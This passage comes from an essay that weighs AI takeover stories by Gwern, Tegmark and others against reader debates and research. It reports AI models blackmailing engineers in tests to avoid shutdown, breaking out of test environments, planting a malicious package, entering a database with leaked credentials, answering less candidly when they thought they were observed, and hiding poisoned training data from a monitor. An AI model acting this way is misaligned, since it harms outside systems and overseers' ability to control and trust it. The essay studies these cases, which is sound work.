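Another dispute concerned MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go. Gwern cites it as a model for how HQU learns to search through possible moves inside its own network. A commenter called LGS objected that MuZero's programmers built the search in by hand. Another, nostalgebraist, replied that the network trains by imitating the results of that search, so it might learn to do some searching itself. LGS accepted that this was possible but wanted evidence, such as the network beating human players at Go without the added search. The plot doesn't depend on the answer, because Clippy runs an explicit search once it has rented enough computers.

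The anonymous commenter, who works on cryptography, also objected to the theft. The fictional currency relies on zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Clippy exploits an error in how these proofs handle floating-point numbers, the format computers use for approximate decimals. The commenter said that practical systems use whole numbers, and that nobody builds a floating-point version because it could take minutes or hours to compute instead of a second. Gwern replied that cryptocurrencies are full of terrible design decisions, and that the inefficiency might help hide a flaw. In the story, the designers planted the flaw on purpose. The commenter is more convincing about normal practice, but Clippy only needs one currency to have a serious flaw.

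The objection about reward is more fundamental. One reader pointed out that reward makes the actions that earned it more likely in future, but this doesn't mean the system learns to want reward, any more than practising chess has to produce a desire for rating points. It's therefore unclear why HQU would care about a huge imagined score. Gwern avoids part of this problem by giving HQU a component that predicts reward and lets it compare plans, so that it does choose by expected reward. But the predictor would have to give a sensible score to world conquest, which is unlike anything in its training, and it might just as easily produce nonsense. Other readers wondered why an AI that can rewrite its own reward wouldn't set it to infinity and stop there. The story's AI wants to protect its computers for ever, but Gwern assumes this motive rather than deriving it from known results.

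PoignardAzur argued that people could shut down the main internet exchanges and data centres within minutes. Even if they didn't, Clippy would have to keep the power stations running once everyone was dead, and would soon need replacements for mines, pipelines and lorries, using only the robots it could build in a few days. Gwern answered that readers keep missing the story's nuclear war and engineered plagues. Gwern also argued that satellite internet is hard to switch off, that computers alone need far less electricity than a whole civilisation, and that Clippy would have plenty of time to solve the rest. PoignardAzur conceded that Clippy could kill everyone and might succeed in the long run, but doubted that it would survive, because it would face years of rebuilding and a single solar storm could destroy it early on.

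Humans would die either way, but the rejoinder is relevant to Clippy's motive. An AI that wants to collect reward forever has good reason not to attack until robots can maintain its machines, and that wait would give people more time to notice it.

### Can stories about evil AI make AI worse?

In response to the "I am Clippy" step, a reader named Yitz suggested that if an AI can identify with a villain it reads about, people should fill the internet with plausible stories about friendly AI. The user iceman posted a mock-serious comment to that end, telling future AIs that they were more likely to be CelestAI, a fictional AI that satisfies human values "through friendship and ponies". Someone else objected that HQU adopts Clippy's plan because it would earn it more reward, and that a friendly story gives it no such incentive. Another reader asked whether Gwern could keep the Clippy story away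 from web crawlers.

Researchers have since tested the idea that texts about badly behaved AIs teach a model to predict that AIs behave badly, and so lead it to behave badly itself. They call this self-fulfilling misalignment. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch that differed only in their training texts about AI. For two of the versions, they added synthetic articles, stories and film plots, which made up about 1% of the training data. They then gave the models 4,174 dilemmas, each with one acceptable and one harmful option. The added texts covered situations like those in only some of the dilemmas. The table gives the share of harmful choices before any further training.

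| What the model read | Questions the added texts covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus stories of misbehaving AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus stories of well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

What people write about AI affects how a model answers, but adding more bad examples did little extra harm, and none on questions the examples didn't cover. After the standard training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, the model given extra bad examples did better than the one trained on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to correct later. These results weakly support hiding Gwern's story and better support writing stories about friendly AIs. But the added texts came to about five billion tokens (word fragments), far more than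 volunteers could post. The test also used multiple-choice questions, and a model may behave differently when it can take actions.

The closest trial of Yitz's proposal comes from Anthropic, whose Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers in tests to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) say they think the models took the test for the opening of a dramatic story and acted as they expected an AI in such a story to act. They write that these expectations "most likely" came from science fiction. Training a model on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs, roughly the length of a hundred novels, lowered its rate of misconduct, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. Training on a larger set that included documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Anthropic put the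 stories into the training data directly instead of relying on a web crawler to find them.

The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since October 2025 has scored zero on the blackmail-type test, but a score near zero can mislead. Kutasov and colleagues say that Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the test. Its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 or the 4.6 models. Anthropic also trained Haiku 4.5, the first model with a zero in The Next Web's account, on such scenarios.

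Models can also take on a bad character in a way that resembles HQU asking itself what Clippy would do. The AI safety researcher Owain Evans told 80,000 Hours about models that sometimes reasoned they should adopt a "bad boy persona" and then behaved badly. MoogleBook's failure to filter out the Clippy text resembles a result in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), in which Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues told Claude to write training data that would corrupt a small model without alerting a monitor. After enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play. Unlike a stray web page, though, Claude was trying to cause harm on instructions and could practise against the monitor.

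The models in these experiments changed through training on many examples, so none of the experiments reproduces HQU's wager. HQU changes its behavior after reading one text, because the imagined reward is large enough to outweigh its tiny probability.

### The intrusions of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI companies reported that their models really had broken into outside systems. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mentions this disclosure and describes three cases of its own, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth. In all four of Anthropic's cases, Claude had to find a secret on a fictional company's computer. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration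 error in an outside partner's test environment had left it open. A separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, is closer to HQU's situation. The testers gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, and it took unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

The worst of the four cases also involved Mythos 5. It uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to enter a security company's database. It kept stating that the internet it had reached was a simulation. When Anthropic later showed other copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, those copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion about 1% of the time. Mythos 5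 treated the real world as part of a fictional exercise, the reverse of HQU, which takes a piece of fiction as a possible description of itself.

The motives also differ. HQU breaks in because it expects endless reward, whereas Anthropic found no goal in its models beyond the assigned task. It describes them as reckless, willing to do harm to finish an exercise, and as biased towards interpreting the evidence in ways that let them continue. A reminder of the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when given immediately before the next step, but in only 40% when given three steps earlier. This kind of persistence requires no ambition or concept of self, so it is an easier route to a break-in than the one Gwern imagined, but it also gives a model no reason to go on to conquer anything.

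The real cases also ended very differently. The library removed the malicious package within an hour, and none of the models tried to work with other agents. One model stopped when it identified its target as real, though it continued in most replays.

The evidence on concealment is a little less clear. Anthropic saw no attempt to hide what had happened, whereas Clippy covers its tracks from the start. But when asked about possible harm, Mythos 5 admitted it 27% of the time if it thought the answer was private and 13% otherwise. Its written reasoning would also have led one of the company's new monitors to wrongly accept that the internet was simulated. These are Anthropic's findings about its own models, and METR has agreed to investigate independently.

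The fourth intrusion happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August, after its first search of the records had missed it. MoogleBook's failure to notice a copy of HQU leaving overnight is one of the more believable steps in the story.

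## Whether the stories persuade, and whether they should

Tegmark ends the Omega story by asking whether something like it could happen, and whether the reader would want it to. A reader can think such a takeover possible without thinking it likely. The second question is about values, because anyone who likes the calmer politics and falling poverty of the Omegas' world has to decide how much it matters that nobody knows who rules it.

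Gwern's opening note offers the story as a way to "defamiliarize the 2022 state of machine learning", or make research that readers already know about look strange again. In the LessWrong comments, Gwern proposed doing this by printing the story twice, first without links and then with all of them. On the first reading, a sceptic would keep thinking that the technology was made up and that "nothing remotely like that does or even could exist". On the second, the same reader would find a research paper linked from a phrase that had sounded invented, and think "huh, that's weird. oh, I missed that paper".

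Gwern worried about overestimating how many people would read the story twice. Another user, Ben Pace, guessed that ten people would skim it for every one who read it twice. Gwern thought a button for showing the links wouldn't help much, because first-time visitors almost never use a feature they have to switch on. Gwern's solution was a "reader mode" that hides the links until the reader reaches the end of the page, then shows them all at once. Readers can see a link earlier by hovering over its phrase.

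### How readers responded

Reviews and comments give some idea of a story's effect, though only on people who chose to write about it. In *The dangerous allure of advanced AI*, the physicist Brian Keating (2018) liked Tegmark's opening, which he wrote reads as if "ripped from a screenplay", and found the book's case for extreme care with AI persuasive. He also praised the book's reasoning, classification scheme and illustrations, so it's hard to know how much the story helped persuade him.

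Two other reviewers judged the book as a whole and didn't discuss the Omega story. Rose (2017), in *When Machines Run Amok*, complained that Tegmark neither refutes nor champions most of his possible futures, which makes the exercise seem "divorced from reality". Rose understood that Tegmark did this to make readers decide what they want, and called the idea noble but a little naive. The same complaint could apply to the questions after the Omega story, since Tegmark doesn't say there how worried readers should be.

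The historian Yuval Noah Harari, in a Guardian review reprinted as Gulf News' *We are ignoring the AI apocalypse*, feared that many or most readers would not follow Tegmark to the cosmic scale of the later chapters. He wrote that political systems can barely plan for decades, and that people had Donald Trump and Brexit to deal with. This is less of a problem for the Omega story, which takes place over a few years and involves films, news channels and elections. In *Review of Max Tegmark's 'Life 3.0'*, Johnson (2026), a technical writer, compared the chapter on cosmic energy to Star Trek, but learned from the Omega story that an AI could gain power by a quiet economic route that nobody expected.

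Some of Gwern's readers said the story changed how they thought. One, who follows machine learning mainly through Gwern's writing, was impressed that every link seemed to lead to a clear example, and said concrete scenarios like this are worth a lot "for helping build intuition". Another found it useful for understanding how AI might develop.

The cryptography researcher who objected to the theft in the story had the opposite experience. Whenever the plot reached a subject the researcher knew, Gwern seemed ignorant of it, which made the researcher doubt Gwern's knowledge of the rest. Gwern defended the alleged mistakes one by one, but the researcher wasn't convinced and ended the exchange.

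Readers can reasonably trust a writer less after finding errors in the only parts they can check. But the plot could work with a different theft, so the researcher had more reason to doubt Gwern's expertise than to reject the whole scenario. The first reader's enthusiasm is also weak evidence, because someone who learns about the field mainly from Gwern isn't well placed to notice Gwern's mistakes. LessWrong attracts people who already take AI risk seriously, and the comments don't record how likely anyone thought a takeover was before reading.

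### Are the links a "Gish gallop"?

A user called Jiro described the links in Gwern's story as a Gish gallop, a debating tactic in which someone makes so many weak points that an opponent can't answer them all. Another commenter replied that the points in a Gish gallop are independent, so the speaker can ignore a refutation and move on to the next point. Gwern's links support the steps of a single argument, so refuting an essential step damages the whole plot.

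The user habryka thought giving references was better than leaving the assumptions unstated, and asked whether any of the linked articles failed to support the claims they were cited for. LGS gave the disputed MuZero reference as an example. It originally linked to the first MuZero paper. Gwern later changed the link to a page listing many papers, and LGS couldn't tell which one was supposed to show a network learning to search.

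Rob Bensinger, who thought Jiro's accusation unfair, described a better way to make it. A critic could open the first three links, explain what is wrong with each, and predict that the others would have problems too. If the story's realism depended on details that failed this check, Bensinger wrote, it would be "a dishonest magic trick". This test would expose a very badly sourced story but could easily miss a few faulty links. If one link in ten is bad, three links chosen at random will all be good about 73% of the time (0.9^3). A good link may also support less than the plot needs, since a paper can show that a technique exists without showing that it would work for HQU.

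The commenter who defended the links is right about the structure of the argument. But most readers face the same practical difficulty as in a Gish gallop, because they don't have time to read all the papers and may treat the number of links as a sign of quality. Gwern seems to have understood how this looks, since the imagined sceptic thinks the words "gish galloping" during the first reading.

Another defence is that the story doesn't have to be likely to serve its purpose. Davidmanheim wrote that this purpose was to show that nearly every objection to AI being dangerous fails. Near the end, Gwern mocks at length the objection that an AI doesn't really think, conceding that Clippy2 only "fake-plans" and "fake-learns" before adding that the deaths are real. Gwern explained in the comments that consciousness matters to safety only if an AI without it would be unable to do something important.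 That argument is sound, but it doesn't depend on the story.

It is harder to dismiss the objection that Clippy doesn't show how often a safeguard would fail. In the story, HQU stays below the limit at which companies have to report a training run, which shows that such a limit can't guarantee safety. But a rule that caught nine dangerous runs out of ten would still be well worth having.

### What imagining a story does to belief

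Psychologists have found that imagining an event can make people think it more likely, even if they learn nothing new about it. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the coming US presidential election. Those who imagined Carter winning rated his chances higher than those who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or bad season for a college football team. Imagining a good season made them more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but it didn't change their predictions of the team's record.

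Some of the students also had to explain the imagined outcome, but this made no difference to their predictions. Carroll concluded that people judge an event more likely when it is easier to imagine. This is a problem for any takeover story, because a vivid plot makes a takeover easier to imagine whether or not its steps could work.

A story's persuasiveness also depends on how absorbed the reader becomes. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, ran four experiments, with 97, 69, 274 and 258 participants. In the first three, people read about a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. They rated their absorption on 15 items, such as how easily they could picture the events. More absorbed readers held beliefs closer to those the story implied and noticed fewer false notes in it. In the fourth experiment,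 which used a different story, reading instructions that reduced absorption also weakened the story's effect on beliefs.

Labelling a story as fact or fiction generally made no difference. Gwern's subtitle calls Clippy a "fictional short story", but this may do little to stop an absorbed reader from believing it. *Life 3.0* is written for a general audience, so most people would probably find its story more absorbing than Gwern's. They may therefore be less likely to notice that the market for small online tasks is too small to produce the Omegas' profits. Many readers will find Gwern's jargon harder to follow, and their confusion may protect them a little from being persuaded. *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, a later study of 152 students, found that absorbed readers also thought a story more realistic. This is only a correlation, and it may be that readers get absorbed more easily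 in a story that seems realistic.

Readers who raise their estimate after reading a story therefore haven't necessarily learned anything from it. They should be able to name what they learned. Discovering that researchers train AIs on live websites, for example, is a reason to take HQU's escape more seriously, but finding Clippy frightening is not. Gwern's second reading helps by giving readers something to check, but they reach it only after they have already imagined the whole catastrophe.

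### Experiments on warnings about AI

None of the experiments on AI warnings gave people Tegmark's or Gwern's story to read. The closest is Field's (2025) survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Each expert read one of four texts: an argument by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older essay on dangerous technologies, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a news article that didn't mention catastrophe. Concern rose slightly overall, but Field found no statistically significant effect or difference between the texts. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text if the groups were equal, so the survey could easily have missed a modest effect.

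Members of the public seem easier to influence, at least for an hour. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic AI risks, and these readers' views changed substantially. Describing AI in more or less human terms had little or no effect on other groups. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such warnings crowd out other worries. DIZH, a Zurich research programme, reports that their three experiments involved over 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. The warnings made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about AI's present harms, according to the review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). Hoes and Gilardi use "narrative" to mean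 a way of presenting AI's dangers, with or without a plot.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people before and after a talk at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Nate Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study. The study had no control group, and people who had just heard him speak may have felt some pressure to agree.

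Frightening people is different from getting them to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme at mobilising them, in every demographic group. The most effective themes were jobs and children. Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to use those themes, so they aren't neutral, but their result is compatible with Hou's because someone can believe a warning and still care more about their job.

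Part of the difficulty may be that readers don't see themselves in the story. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people spend about six minutes writing with an AI about how a policy failure would affect their own lives. One experiment, with 1,007 people, was about cuts to science funding, and another, with 894, was about a cyberattack on satellites. Compared with reading an expert's story on the same subject, the writing made the risk feel closer by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary). Support for the related policies rose by 0.16 in the first experiment and 0.54 in the second, quite different amounts given how similar the changes in feeling were. Neither Tegmark nor Gwern gives an ordinary person much of a part. A version about the reader's own town might feel closer, but it wouldn't be better evidence that a takeover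 is likely.

### Two later stories: *AI 2027* and Sable

Writers have since tried to fix some of these weaknesses. *AI 2027* (April 2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, follows a fictional company called OpenBrain month by month. In one of its two endings, AI kills humanity, as in Gwern's story. In the other, people keep control of AI but a small committee holds much of the power, which is closer to Tegmark's story.

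Unlike the earlier stories, *AI 2027* includes dated forecasts that anyone can check. It predicted that by the middle of 2025 AI agents would solve 85% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults. The best models were at about 75% that August, so the forecast was somewhat too early. Such results help readers judge how well *AI 2027* predicts the speed of progress, but they are much weaker evidence about whether an AI would turn on its makers, the step sceptics doubt most.

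Trippenbach and colleagues argue that *AI 2027* is unpersuasive because people underestimate exponential growth, so the scenario "feels" unrealistic to the public and is easy to dismiss. They didn't test this claim on anyone. Kokotajlo and colleagues can reply that they were trying to predict accurately, and that they offered prizes for competing scenarios. A correct forecast of exponential growth would also feel unrealistic to people who underestimate it, and the dates let those people find out that they were wrong.

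Yudkowsky and Soares tell the other story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). A company leaves its new AI, Sable, working on hard mathematical problems overnight. Sable reasons in a form that people can't read, gets copies of itself out of the company, gathers money and human helpers, and later releases an engineered disease. Johnson saw the same quiet route to power in this story as in the Omega story.

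The weakest part of the plot is Sable's sudden rise. A commercial model becomes able to outwit its makers during a single run, much as HQU does, and a reader who expects gradual progress has little reason to accept this. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that they aren't predicting the details, and that someone who plays chess against a far stronger program can be confident of losing without knowing which moves it will make. This is a fair defence of their conclusion, provided the reader already agrees that the AI would be that much stronger and would oppose us. But if the details can all be wrong without weakening the argument, readers shouldn't treat convincing details as support for it.
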